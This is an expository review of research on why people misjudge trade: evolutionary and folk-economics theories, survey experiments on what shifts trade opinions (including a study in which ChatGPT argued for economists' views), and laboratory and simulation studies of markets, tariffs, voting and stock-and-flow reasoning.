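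The economist Paul Rubin had published a similar idea in 2003 in *Folk economics*, which opens with Friedrich Hayek's statement that human instincts were adapted to "life in the small roving bands or troops" of our ancestors. Rubin argued that people untrained in economics think mainly about how wealth is divided and neglect how it is produced, because those ancestors saw little specialisation or economic growth. His version does not depend on rivalry between groups, so it could explain zero-sum beliefs about two neighbours as easily as about two nations.

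In other work, Boyer notes, Rubin described trade as an outgrowth of human cooperation and thought that people's evolved preference for choosing their own partners would favour free exchange. Human evolution can therefore be used to explain both why people like trade and why they distrust it.

### Objections and replies

*Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?* (Johnson 2018), one of 32 commentaries on Boyer and Petersen's theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, reported that people see Arizona as losing to Iowa when Arizonans import shoes from Iowa. They see a bigger loss when the shoes come from Thailand, so foreignness matters, but rivalry between nations cannot be the whole explanation. The result also qualifies Caplan's remark that nobody worries about the trade balance between California and Nevada. People may not raise the subject themselves, but they apply the same reasoning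 when asked about trade between American states.

A defender of the theory could answer that states are rival groups too. The original article cites experiments in which people favour members of groups the experimenter has just invented. But if Arizona and Iowa count as rivals, so should Vermont and Texas, and the theory loses one of its clearest predictions.

Johnson's best objection concerns who people think is winning. The alliance system leads people to see a rival's gain as their own side's loss, but it does not determine which side of a trade they think has gained. Foragers had no money, so someone who reasoned like a forager might well think that America was winning, since it gets useful goods from China in return for paper. People usually say the opposite. To explain this, Boyer and Petersen need something like the belief that money is worth more than the goods it buys, and that belief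 alone can explain much of the hostility to imports.

He also argues that if human minds evolved in a world of barter, people should see the gains from barter more easily than the gains from sale. In the experiments, they found it harder. This objection is weaker, because several of his barters involved nearly identical goods. A forager who swapped meat for a stone tool had a much more obvious reason to trade than someone who swaps one handbag for another. A fairer test would use goods that the two people clearly need in different amounts.

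In his commentary *Folk-economics* (2018), the philosopher and economist Don Ross questions whether the theory needs evolved systems. He points out that nearly all the beliefs on Boyer and Petersen's list concern the economy as a whole. People may simply be extending what they have learned from their own dealings in markets to a scale where it no longer holds. For example, they may reason that because a family that spends more than it earns gets into trouble, a country that imports more than it exports must be in trouble too. The English winemaker in the Ricardo example made the same kind of mistake.

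Ross's explanation needs fewer assumptions, but it does not easily cover Johnson's results. Participants doubted that buyers gain even when they buy haircuts and chocolate bars. They had plenty of experience with such purchases, and no change of scale could mislead them. Unless they were remembering purchases they regretted, that experience should have taught them that buyers do gain. One way to test Ross's idea would be to compare shoppers with shopkeepers, whose experience is in selling.

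Other commentators objected that different combinations of evolved systems could explain each belief. Hostility to Chinese imports, for instance, might come from the alliance system, as Boyer and Petersen say. It might also come from free-rider detection, if people think China breaks the rules of trade, or from partner choice, if they doubt that Chinese firms are reliable. Evidence that China follows the rules should reassure people if they mainly resent cheating, but make little difference if they mainly see a rival. Until someone tests such predictions, the theory can explain almost any opinion about trade after the fact.

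In their reply, *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy*, Boyer and Petersen (2018) maintain that evolved features of the mind explain why people notice some parts of the economy and miss others. They also explain more precisely how folk-economic beliefs spread, and try to clear up misunderstandings about how evolutionary psychology treats differences between people. They doubt that general-purpose biases can explain the beliefs, because studies of children suggest that experience of a particular environment tunes the mind's specialised systems. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks evolved systems must work identically in everyone, but it makes their view harder to distinguish from Ross's, since both now expect experience to shape what people believe.

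### From a shirt to a trade policy

Johnson and colleagues did not ask participants about trade policy, so their experiments do not establish their claim to have "a good idea about why many people oppose free trade". A purchase in their scenarios involves only a buyer and a seller, whereas the argument over imports is largely about other people. If Sally buys a foreign shirt, she and the foreign maker may both gain while a tailor in her town loses work. Someone who rated all twelve exchanges as good for both sides could still oppose imports for the tailor's sake without contradiction.

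Participants tended to think that sellers win and buyers lose, and politicians often talk about exports as gains and imports as losses. This belief may influence votes more than shopping. Someone who says that buyers usually lose will still buy a shirt, because they can see in the shop whether they want it. Voters cannot inspect a trade agreement in this way, so they have to rely more on general beliefs about who gains.

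If beliefs about simple exchanges largely determined views on trade, however, education should affect both. Caplan found that more educated Americans answered policy questions more like economists. The supplement to *Win–win denial* pools 1,188 participants from all the experiments and finds that neither education nor the number of economics courses taken made a clear difference to how people judged exchanges. People who rated their knowledge of economics higher were slightly more likely to see gains, while those who had studied business or economics (mostly business) were slightly less likely to. Perhaps schooling changes opinions about trade without changing how people think about a purchase.

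Political views made no clear difference to how people judged the exchanges either, although zero-sum language is common in politics. *The politics of zero-sum thinking* opens with Bernie Sanders accusing billionaires of waging war on working families and Donald Trump accusing Mexican immigrants of taking American jobs. Both describe one group as gaining at another's expense, but they blame different groups, and that difference would not show up in answers to a question about Sally and Tony. UBC Psychology's *New research* describes evidence that some people have a general zero-sum mindset, which affects how they deal with others at work and in private life. To investigate whether it also shapes their views on tariffs, researchers could ask the same people about both.

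Foreignness is also hard to study with scenarios about individuals. Johnson reports that people judged a single purchase no more harshly when the seller was foreign, and only modestly more harshly when the description covered trade between countries as a whole. Yet they thought Arizona lost more from importing shoes from Thailand than from Iowa. A seller's nationality seems to matter more when people picture trade between two places, as voters usually do when deciding on a tariff, than when they picture two individuals.

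## Randomised survey experiments on what changes opinions about trade

Opposition to trade could come from ignorance of how trade works, from self-interest or from values such as loyalty to fellow citizens. Ordinary surveys can't easily separate the three because educated Americans, for example, tend to know more economics but also to have safer jobs and feel more at ease with foreigners. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, tell the groups different things and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

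The most thorough set of such experiments is in *Understanding of Trade* (2023), by Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva. She surveyed 1,771 Americans online in 2019 and 2,148 members of the labour force in late 2020, then another 967 people in 2023 to check the results.

### What people know

About 80 per cent of Stantcheva's respondents knew what an import tariff is, and two-thirds knew that it raises the domestic price of the taxed good. Seventy-one per cent knew that China was America's largest source of imports, but only 19 per cent knew that Canada was the largest buyer of American exports. Sixty-eight per cent said it could make sense to import cars that the United States can make at lower cost.

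That last answer sounds like Ricardo's, but Stantcheva notes that people may have thought only that foreign cars are different or better. Random guessing would also have got it right half the time. Baron and Kemp's questions about engines and frames were harder to guess, and most people did poorly on them.

Stantcheva also set some harder problems. In one, America exports laptops and imports cars, Germany does the reverse, and German factories find a cheaper way to make cars. People generally saw that cars would get cheaper in America, that imports would rise and that American factories would make fewer cars. When asked what would happen to the wages of American car workers and whether American households would be better off, their answers were close to random. Neither question has a certain answer in theory, although in Samuelson's simple example a country gains when its trading partner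 gets better at making something the partner already exports. People were more confident about progress at home, and most expected that if American firms found a cheaper way to make laptops, pay in the laptop industry would rise and households would be better off.

So people could trace the effects of a change within the car market but not through the rest of the economy, where general equilibrium matters. This does not seem to be due to carelessness, because when Stantcheva offered some respondents in the 2023 survey a chance of a $200 bonus for accuracy, they got no more of the factual questions right overall than the others.

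### One sentence about jobs

If people are unsure how trade affects the country, the wording of a question may influence their answers. Hiscox (2006), in *Through a Glass and Darkly*, tested this in a 2003 telephone survey of American adults. Interviewers asked everyone, "Do you favor or oppose increasing trade with other nations?" Some people first heard an introduction that began "Many people believe":

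| Introduction | In favour of more trade |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Trade creates jobs and lets Americans buy more types of goods at lower prices | 66% |
| Trade leads to job losses and exposes American producers to unfair competition | 54% |
| Both of these | 52% |

The argument against trade reduced support by 17 percentage points. Support was also 5 points lower among people given the argument for trade, but that difference could easily be chance. Hiscox suggests that people may react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain. According to Stantcheva, other researchers have since found the same pattern in Latin America.

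Hiscox concludes that pollsters had overstated opposition to trade because their questions often mentioned protecting jobs or the economy. In a 1995 survey, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that their country should limit imports "in order to protect its national economy". In a Pew survey published in 2003, only 18 per cent called growing trade and business ties a bad thing. Stantcheva's data contain a similar contrast. In her first two surveys, 63 per cent wanted the country to reduce trade barriers. In the third, about 80 per cent were willing to support a petition asking Congress for stronger barriers to "protect American jobs".

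On Econlib (2006), Bryan Caplan drew a gloomier conclusion from Hiscox's results. He argued that open debate favours protection, because voters in a democracy hear both sides, and people who heard both sides were less favourable to trade than people who heard neither. He has a point, since the 71 per cent support for trade among people who heard neither argument is a poor guide to opinion during an election campaign. But a slight majority still favoured more trade after hearing both arguments, and the script put the argument against trade last, which may have made it easier to remember.

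Less educated people were more easily swayed by the introductions. So when surveys find more support for trade among the educated, some of that gap may reflect how people react to a question that mentions jobs.

In a second experiment, Hiscox told some people that most leading economists favour freer trade. Support rose substantially, and the argument about job losses had less effect. Sapienza and Zingales tried something similar about a decade later and barely changed opinions of NAFTA. This may be because Hiscox asked about trade in general, while they asked whether NAFTA had made Americans better off on average, and many people already had firm views on NAFTA. The 2008 financial crisis also came between the two surveys and may have damaged economists' reputation.

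### Explaining the gains from trade

In *Why Don't Trade Preferences Reflect Economic Self-Interest?*, Rho and Tomz (2015) found that most voters did not understand the economic effects of protection. When the researchers explained the classical case for free trade, rather than just reporting that economists favour it, support for protection fell sharply. Women had been more protectionist than men, but this gap disappeared after the explanation.

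In her 2019 survey, Stantcheva used short animated videos about two countries that trade cars and clothing. The "efficiency" video explained how trade can raise productivity by giving firms larger markets, more competition and access to foreign technology. The "distributive" video explained that consumers gain from cheaper and more varied goods. It also said that workers in the exporting industry gain, that workers in the other industry may lose their jobs or take lower pay, and that the government can help those who lose out with unemployment benefits and training. The "economist" video combined the two, and a control group watched no video.

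The 2020 survey used prompts that asked people to think about how trade affects either their own shopping or their own job, without giving them any information. The table shows how each video or prompt changed support for freer trade, in percentage points, and support for government help to workers and the poor, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

| | Support for freer trade | Support for government help |
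|---|---|---|
| Efficiency video | +13 | no clear change |
| Distributive video | 0 | +0.30 |
| Economist video | +4 (could be chance) | +0.18 |
| Prompt about own job | −7 | no clear change |
| Prompt about own shopping | +3 (could be chance) | no clear change |

The 13-point rise is strong evidence that an explanation can increase support for trade, but it is less clear that people learned the explanation. Viewers of the efficiency video were no more likely than the control group to say that trade increases innovation, competitiveness or growth. Viewers of the economist video were more likely to say so, yet their support for trade hardly changed. The efficiency video also made people 11 points more likely to want protection for new American industries, even though it made a case for trade. Perhaps it gave viewers a good impression of trade and of competitive American firms without teaching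 them much about how the two are connected.

The distributive and economist videos unintentionally made viewers about 10 points less likely than the control group to say that both countries gain when they trade. Both videos mention workers who lose from trade, and some viewers may have concluded that a country loses if some of its people do.

Stantcheva's efficiency video succeeded where Hiscox's one-sentence argument for trade failed, possibly because the video went through the reasoning. The subject may also have mattered, since her video was about productivity and his argument cited jobs and low prices. Her prompt about shopping, which dealt with prices and variety, did no better than his sentence. Cheaper goods therefore look like a weak argument in both studies, although neither researcher compared a long explanation about prices with one about productivity.

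### Thinking about one's own job

The shopping prompt asked, for example, whether people could think of foreign-made goods they regularly bought. Most people probably gain from trade as shoppers, but they are not sure of it. Only 46 per cent thought trade had lowered the prices of things they buy, though 66 per cent thought it had increased variety. Nobody can see what a shirt would have cost without imports, and a reminder to think about prices doesn't change that.

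The job prompt asked people how likely they were to lose their job to outsourcing, offshoring or automation within ten years because of foreign competition. Only 19 per cent thought this likely, yet support for trade in the prompted group fell by 7 points. Stantcheva treats this as evidence of self-interest. But the question may also have worried people by suggesting a risk that some of them had never considered.

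Hiscox's introduction about job losses had more than twice the effect, although it was about the country as a whole. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but his result suggests that people care about more than their own jobs. That does not necessarily make them altruistic. *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017) quotes an earlier argument by the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet that people who vote on the state of the national economy may have the same motives as people who vote on their own finances, but use different information. A worker may oppose trade because she sees layoffs elsewhere as a warning about her own job.

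Rho and Tomz tested self-interest more directly by telling people how trade barriers affect different groups. People became more likely to choose the policy that benefited them, but also more sensitive to the interests of others. The selfish reaction was stronger, so Rho and Tomz infer that voters' views would follow their interests more closely if they knew more about who gains and loses. Economic education might therefore make some people more protectionist, because they would learn that they lose from freer trade.

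Stantcheva's distributive video also described winners and losers, but it left average support for trade unchanged. This is consistent with Rho and Tomz, because likely winners may have become more favourable to trade and likely losers less so, with the two shifts cancelling out. Her video also mentioned help for the losers, which could have offset the effect of hearing about their losses.

Respondents who felt that trade had made them worse off were 22 percentage points less likely than the rest to support freer trade, and 32 points less likely to say that it had increased American economic growth. Stantcheva estimates that about 70 per cent of the gap in support is associated with such broader beliefs, including whether losers can be compensated. The remaining 30 per cent or so may be self-interest. People who felt hurt by trade may be treating their own lives as evidence about the whole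 economy, or they may find it comforting to believe that what hurt them hurts everyone. Her data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Help for the losers

Most people accept the premise of economists' compensation test. Stantcheva found that 62 per cent of respondents thought appropriate policies could compensate the losers from trade. Other things equal, these respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to support freer trade than those who thought compensation was impossible, the largest gap for any yes-or-no belief about trade.

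Her paper is inconsistent about which belief matters most. The main text ranks the belief in compensation first, but the abstract gives first place to the belief that trade makes the economy more efficient. The different scales may explain this. Efficiency beliefs are combined in an index, and a one-unit increase in the index is associated with 8 points more support. That unit seems to be one standard deviation. If so, the equivalent figure for compensation is about 6 points, so efficiency has a slightly stronger association with support.

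The compensation question also has a flaw. Respondents had to choose between two statements, that more trade can make everyone better off if the losers receive transfers, or that it will be impossible to compensate the losers. Someone who already likes trade will find the first statement attractive whatever they think of transfers. Stantcheva did not run an experiment that changed only the belief in compensation, so she has not shown that promising help would increase support for trade.

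Her respondents also said only that compensation was possible. They may still have doubted that the government would pay it, as many people in Sapienza and Zingales's survey doubted that the promised tax cuts would happen.

The distributive video is still good evidence about values. People who learned that trade harms some workers became more supportive of government help, but no less supportive of trade. When Stantcheva asked for the best way to help American workers, 53 per cent chose direct assistance and retraining, and 36 per cent chose limits on imports. Most people who worry about workers harmed by trade seem to want to help them without limiting imports.

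### Why offshoring provokes more opposition

In an experiment published in 2020, which Stantcheva summarises, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs for various reasons. Respondents demanded more protection when the cause was trade, especially when a firm had outsourced the work to a developing country.

This may be because a tariff looks like a suitable remedy when work has gone abroad, since it might bring the work back, but would do little for a factory that closed because of bad management. The size of the workers' loss does not explain the difference, since the displaced factory workers in Kletzer's study fared about equally badly with or without much import competition. Developing countries may have drawn a stronger reaction than rich ones because people see competition from low-paid workers as unfair, or object to firms that profit from it,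 as Kemp's participants did. The usefulness of tariffs does not explain that stronger reaction, because a tariff can keep out German goods as easily as Indian ones.

They may also be more suspicious of some foreigners than of others. Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz found in 2009 that Americans' views on trade had more to do with anxiety about outsiders than with self-interest. This is compatible with Stantcheva's evidence about jobs because the two studies measured different things. Mansfield and Mutz looked at which existing attitudes go with opposition to trade, while Stantcheva tested whether prompting people to think about their jobs changes their answers. Raising a worry can change many people's answers even if that worry explains little of why they disagreed before.

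People's answers also depend on what they are asked about trade. More patriotic respondents in Stantcheva's surveys were no less likely than others to support free trade in general, but they were more likely to say that limiting imports was the best way to help American workers, and to want protection for heavy industry and food.

Hostility to a particular country can also have economic causes. When Stantcheva asked which countries America should be cautious about trading with, 69 per cent of respondents named China and 46 per cent named Russia. Those who named China were more likely to believe that trade hurts American workers and to live in areas that had faced heavy competition from Chinese imports. Respondents' views on trade differed little according to whether they named Russia, so concern about Russia was probably about security or politics.

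### Research findings in the middle of a tariff dispute

Most of these experiments dealt with trade in general. *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (Jo 2026) reports an online survey from 11 April 2025 that tested the effect of facts about a specific policy, the sweeping new tariffs President Trump had announced nine days earlier. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had already heard of the tariffs. Even before receiving any information, 82 per cent expected them to raise inflation. The parties disagreed more about unemployment, which 83 per cent of Democrats but only 40 per cent of Republicans expected to rise. About a third of Republicans thought it would fall.

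Some people then read one of three summaries of research on the 2018-2019 tariff war between the United States and China. One group read that a 10 per cent tariff had raised import prices by about 9.4 per cent. Another read that the tariffs had not created jobs in the protected industries, while foreign retaliation had destroyed some jobs, particularly in farming regions. The third read about falls in share prices after tariff announcements.

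People who read the summary about prices raised their forecast of inflation over the next year by about half a percentage point. The summary about jobs had the largest effect on expected unemployment. The partisan gap in expected inflation widened because Democrats reacted more strongly to the evidence on prices, but the gap in expectations about jobs narrowed because Republicans became more pessimistic. None of the summaries had much effect on approval of the administration or support for its policies.

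The comparisons between parties are tentative. Hirs-Garzón, Hwang and Jo planned for only 200 people in each group, or roughly 100 from each party, according to the trial's registry entry, *How Partisanship Shapes Economics Expectations* (2026). They also registered the trial ten months after it began, so the entry cannot rule out that they chose what to emphasise after seeing the results. The entry lists two further groups, who read Fox News or New York Times reports of the Federal Reserve chair's comments on tariffs, but Jo's summary does not give their results.

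Still, the trial is evidence against a simple version of the ignorance theory, in which people support tariffs because they do not know what tariffs do, since participants changed their forecasts but not their politics. Guisinger (2019) argues in *Trade Policy is Back in the News* that views on trade now tend to follow party loyalty instead of shaping it, which may explain the result. Someone who supports a tariff because their party does has little reason to change sides over half a point of inflation. A person can also accept that a tariff will raise prices and still think it worthwhile.

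### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a video or a summary, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with a version of ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. All the participants held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. The two about trade were that trade deficits are bad because "factories here shrink and jobs leave", and that buying American-made products makes the country wealthier. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, without inventing evidence.

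Among people who were not warned about the chatbot, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Thirty-four per cent of them dropped the belief completely or switched to the economists' view. The effect was about the same for the two trade topics.

These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much their answers would have changed without it. Agreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers chose people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement, and some of them would have given a weaker answer the second time.

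The researchers did randomise a warning about bias. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive. Their agreement then fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less than without the warning. They also wrote and argued back more. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so people's trust in it seems to have affected how far they accepted its arguments. Economists who want to persuade the public face the same difficulty.

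The belief about trade deficits is also not entirely wrong. Participants could instead answer that deficits "aren't automatically bad". A person could reasonably believe this and also believe that imports had closed factories in their town. Someone who switches to this answer has moved closer to economists' opinion, but may not have corrected a mistake.

### How long the effects last

Hiscox's interviewers asked their question immediately after reading the introduction. Stantcheva, Jo's team, and DiGiuseppe and Robison all measured the effects within the same survey, and Stantcheva's median respondent finished hers in 33 minutes in 2019 and 22 minutes in 2020. We therefore know only that these effects last for minutes. They might last much longer, but none of these researchers reports surveying the same people again.

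Conversations may have the best chance of a lasting effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an earlier experiment in which talking to a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Changes in opinion about trade may be less likely to last, because politicians and news reports regularly repeat the opposing argument. In Hiscox's survey, one sentence about job losses cancelled any effect of hearing the case for trade.

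Losing a job changes opinions about trade much more than a prompt or a video does. Stantcheva cites a study by Mansfield, Mutz and Devon Brackbill, which found that Americans who lost jobs in import-competing industries after the recession of 2007 to 2009 became more opposed to trade.

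## Laboratory markets and simulated systems

Someone who loses a job to imports learns about trade from experience, but sees only a tiny part of the economy. In a laboratory, researchers can build an economy small enough to observe completely. They decide what each participant can make and what each good is worth, so they can calculate what a theory implies and compare it with what people do. They can also run the same economy with and without a tariff, which nobody can do with a real country.

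### A two-country economy

Noussair, Plott and Riezman (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Patterns of International Trade*, simulated pairs of countries with 8 or 16 students at Caltech or the University of Iowa. Some students owned labour, identified in the instructions only by a letter, and could sell it only to producers in their own country. Producers turned the labour into two goods, Y and Z, and sold them to consumers in either country. In country 1, a unit of labour made 3 units of Y or 1 of Z. In country 2, it made 1 of Y or 2 of Z.

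Each session had 9 to 11 trading periods of ten minutes. Consumers earned money for each unit they held at the end of a period, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. Anyone could post an offer to buy or sell at any time. Students knew their own costs and values but nobody else's, and no one taught them any trade theory.

The table compares two calculated outcomes with an estimate of where the four free-trade sessions were heading. Prices are in francs, the laboratory currency.

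| | Theory, no trade | Theory, free trade | Estimate from the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y made in country 1 | 21 | 36 | 32.7 |
| Y made in country 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Z made in country 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Z made in country 2 | 22 | 32 | 30.9 |
| Country 1's net exports of Y | 0 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Country 2's net exports of Z | 0 | 16 | 16.1 |
| Price of Y | 200 and 520 | 240 | 296 |
| Price of Z | 600 and 260 | 380 | 440 |

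Each country almost stopped making the good in which it had a comparative disadvantage. Their combined output was moving toward about 7 more units of Y and 5 more of Z than the same labour would have made without trade.

The students could do this without understanding Ricardo because they could use prices to compare the value of what their labour could produce. At the estimated prices, a producer in country 1 could use a unit of labour to make Y worth about 890 francs or Z worth 440, and didn't need to know anything about country 2.

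Prices moved towards their theoretical values more slowly than production did, and some never reached them. Competition should have raised the price of labour in country 2 to 760 francs, but the price was heading for about 600. Noussair and colleagues think this is because producers had to pay for labour before they knew what their output would sell for, so they held back and kept some profit as a reward for the risk. In theory, profits should have disappeared, but they only fell as the sessions went on. Statistical tests therefore rejected the free-trade model as an exact description, even though it correctly predicted which goods each country would make and export.

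In three other sessions, country 1 charged a tariff of 400 francs on each unit of Z it imported. In theory, this should have cut trade in Z without changing what either country made. Average exports of Z fell from 10.3 units a period to 2.8, but country 1 also began to make some Z itself, inefficiently, and total production fell. The tariff did more harm than the model predicted.

These sessions did not test the case that people find hardest to believe, in which one country is worse at making both goods, as England is in Ricardo's example. Country 1 was better at making Y and country 2 was better at making Z, so someone who had never heard of comparative advantage, and thought each country should make the good it makes better than the other country does, would have predicted the same trade. The price mechanism should also work when one country is worse at both.

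A second version of the economy comes a little closer, because neither country had better technology; country 1 had more of one input and country 2 had more of the other. Trade again went in the predicted direction, and each input ended up at about the same price in both countries, even though neither could cross the border. The price of the input that was scarce in country 1 was heading for about 234 francs, compared with a calculated 300 to 350 without trade. Stolper and Samuelson expected trade to hold down the pay of scarce labour in the same way. However, consumers in the experiment owned some of both inputs, so none depended entirely on the scarce one.

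### Trade without a market

Unlike the students in those sessions, the participants in *Exchange and Specialisation as a Discovery Process* (Crockett, Smith and Wilson, 2009) had no ready-made market, and the experimenters did not tell them that they could trade. The details here come from the 2006 working paper. Each participant had a house and a field on a computer screen, produced red and blue goods, and earned money by putting them in the house in a fixed proportion. A person working alone could earn at most 26 or 30 cents a period, depending on their type. Two people of different types who specialised completely and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

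Participants could chat, and could drag goods into other people's houses if they thought of trying it. Sixteen of the first 18 groups did, most of them within two periods. Learning to specialise took longer:

| Group size | People who specialised, by the end | Share of possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | almost 50% |
| 4 | 77% | about 50% |
| 8 | 22% | just over 20% |

The average for pairs combines two very different results. Three of the six pairs captured nearly all the gains, and the other three earned about what they could have earned alone. In one successful pair, neither person had traded until the 18th period, when one typed "wonder if u can give me objects". The two compared which colour each made faster, and by the next period both had specialised completely.

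People in larger groups had more possible partners but found it harder to settle on a suitable one. Some paired up with a person of their own type and so had little to gain from trade. Giving four-person groups a full table of what they could produce made no noticeable difference. It helped to start eight people in pairs, merge the pairs into groups of four and then merge those groups. Three of the six economies built this way moved steadily towards the full gains from trade, and two more improved soon after the final merger. Newcomers copied pairs who were already doing well, and some of those pairs coached them.

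Crockett and colleagues link their results to public hostility to outsourcing, which they see as a bias towards the apparent safety of producing at home. But self-sufficiency really was safer in their village, because a person who made only red goods and found no partner earned nothing that period. It was therefore reasonable to stay self-sufficient until a reliable partner turned up. Sessions also lasted only about 90 minutes, and some groups might have specialised with more time.

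### Voting for the wrong game

In both experiments, people decided what to make and whom to trade with. Voters have a different task, because they choose rules for everyone and have to predict how other people will respond. Equilibrium neglect means judging a policy by its direct effect while ignoring how other people's behaviour will change. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, tested for it with two simple games. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and one of the games taxes both choices. The table shows one player's points:

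| | Untaxed game | Taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 3 | 2 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

Two players who follow their own interests earn more in the taxed game, although it looks worse because every payoff is lower. Without the tax, a player always gets 2 more points by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 5 points each. The tax is 1 point for cooperating and 4 for defecting. With it, a player always gets 1 more point by cooperating, so both cooperate and get 8 each.

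The tax raises a player's score from 5 points to 8, but only because behaviour changes. If nobody changed their behaviour, the tax would cut the score from 5 to 1. The player's own switch to cooperation raises it to 2, and the other player's switch then raises it to 8, so nearly all the benefit comes from the other player's switch.

The researchers recruited 768 students at Berkeley and Brown. Students played one of the games for five rounds, and most then voted on which to play next. Overall, 53.6 per cent voted for the untaxed game. The share was 61 per cent when a single majority vote decided the next game, and 53 per cent when the computer picked one student's choice at random. It was still 50 per cent among students who had started with the taxed game, so familiarity does not fully explain the result. Their instructions described the untaxed game as adding a subsidy and did not mention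 a tax.

The taxed game was better for the students. When the computer chose the game, 92 per cent of choices in the taxed game were cooperative, compared with 16 per cent in the untaxed one. In the groups that voted, students averaged 7.7 points a round in the taxed game and 5.9 in the untaxed one.

A vote near 50 per cent could also mean that people were confused and guessed, but the students' predictions make this less likely. Most groups expected cooperation to be about 35 percentage points higher in the taxed game, when the real difference was 76, and students who expected a smaller difference were more likely to vote for the untaxed game. In a further experiment with 192 students, Dal Bó and colleagues showed half of them an earlier group in which people had cooperated equally often in both games. About 76 per cent of these students voted for the untaxed game. The other half saw a group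 in which cooperation had been much higher with the tax, and only 42 per cent voted for the untaxed game. People who were guessing would not have responded so strongly.

Experience helped too. In one version, students voted before each of five rounds, and support for the untaxed game fell from 51 to 28 per cent. Changing the reform can also raise support. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) found in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* that only 27.5 per cent of participants supported a beneficial reform based on a tax, while 70 per cent supported one whose incentives were designed to appeal even to voters who neglect how others will adjust.

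Someone who sees a shirt factory close and does not ask what its workers and customers will do next may be making the same mistake. But the experiment does not explain why that person notices the closure but not the cheaper shirts, which are also a direct effect of imports. Dal Bó and colleagues also chose the numbers so that the adjustment would outweigh the direct loss, but it may not do so in a town where laid-off workers stay idle for years.

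### Orders already on the way

People adjusted to a new game almost at once in the voting experiment, but in the beer distribution game, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they have to cope with delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order beer from the next firm up the chain, which takes several weeks to arrive. The team pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes a customer. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5.

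*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed eleven games played by students and business executives. The teams' average cost was $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information that players had, would have cost $204. Sterman could not calculate the ideal policy, which might have cost even less. Customers' orders doubled, but factories' orders rose on average from 4 cases a week to a peak of 32.

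Players mostly forgot about beer they had ordered but not yet received. On average, they gave orders already placed only about a third of the weight they gave to the stock on hand. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. Suppose a factory is 30 cases short and beer takes three weeks to arrive. If its manager orders 20 cases a week until the first delivery, 60 cases will arrive, twice as many as it needs.

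Most players then blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw the pattern of customer demand, which only the retailers had seen, most drew a large rise followed by a fall. Some did not believe him when he told them that demand had risen once and then stayed constant. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung more widely further up the chain even when all the players knew how likely each level of demand was.

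### Bathtubs and simulated communities

Misunderstanding a delay is one form of a more general difficulty with stocks, such as the water in a bath, and flows, such as the water running in and out. In the first bathtub studies, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave MIT business students graphs of the two flows and asked them to draw the water level. Many drew a level that rose and fell with the inflow. But the level keeps rising as long as water runs in faster than it drains, even while the inflow is falling.

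In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a shop each minute. Almost everyone could tell when the most shoppers entered, but many could not tell when the shop was fullest, which is when departures begin to exceed arrivals. People still made errors when the graph was simpler or the setting more familiar. The same mistake is easy to make about trade. A country whose trade deficit is shrinking still buys more from abroad than it sells, so, other things equal, foreigners' claims on it keep growing.

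In *The Logic of Failure*, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes experiments in which people ran simulated communities. In one, twelve participants had almost unlimited power over Tanaland, a fictional African region. Most improved its medical care and food supply, and life got better for some years, but then the population outgrew the food supply and many people starved. In another experiment, 48 people each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a fictional town, for ten simulated years. The more successful mayors asked more questions about causes and tested their ideas, while the less successful often jumped from one problem to the next. Intelligence test scores explained little of the difference.

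Dörner and his colleagues wrote the equations for these places, so a participant could fail because of an assumption that would be sensible in a real town. Still, doubling the food supply without checking what happens to the population is a mistake in any model where population depends on food.

### Control without explanation

Berry and Broadbent (1984) found that people can also learn to control a system they cannot explain. Their participants managed a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. Output was 20 tons for each worker, minus the previous output, plus or minus a small random amount. If the factory has just made 6,000 tons, a manager who hires 900 workers gets about 12,000 tons. If the manager then keeps 900 workers, output falls back to about 6,000 tons.

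With practice, participants got much better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. People who received an explanation answered the questions better but did not control the factory any better. Dienes and Fahey (1995) later found that people in this task rely heavily on remembering what worked in particular situations, so their skill may not carry over to new ones.

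The trade experiments show a similar gap. Most people did poorly on Baron and Kemp's test of comparative advantage, but Noussair's students solved a related problem by following prices. Neither study gave the same people both tasks, and Noussair's problem was easier because each country was better at one good. Still, people may trade well even if they would score poorly on such a test or could not judge a trade policy.

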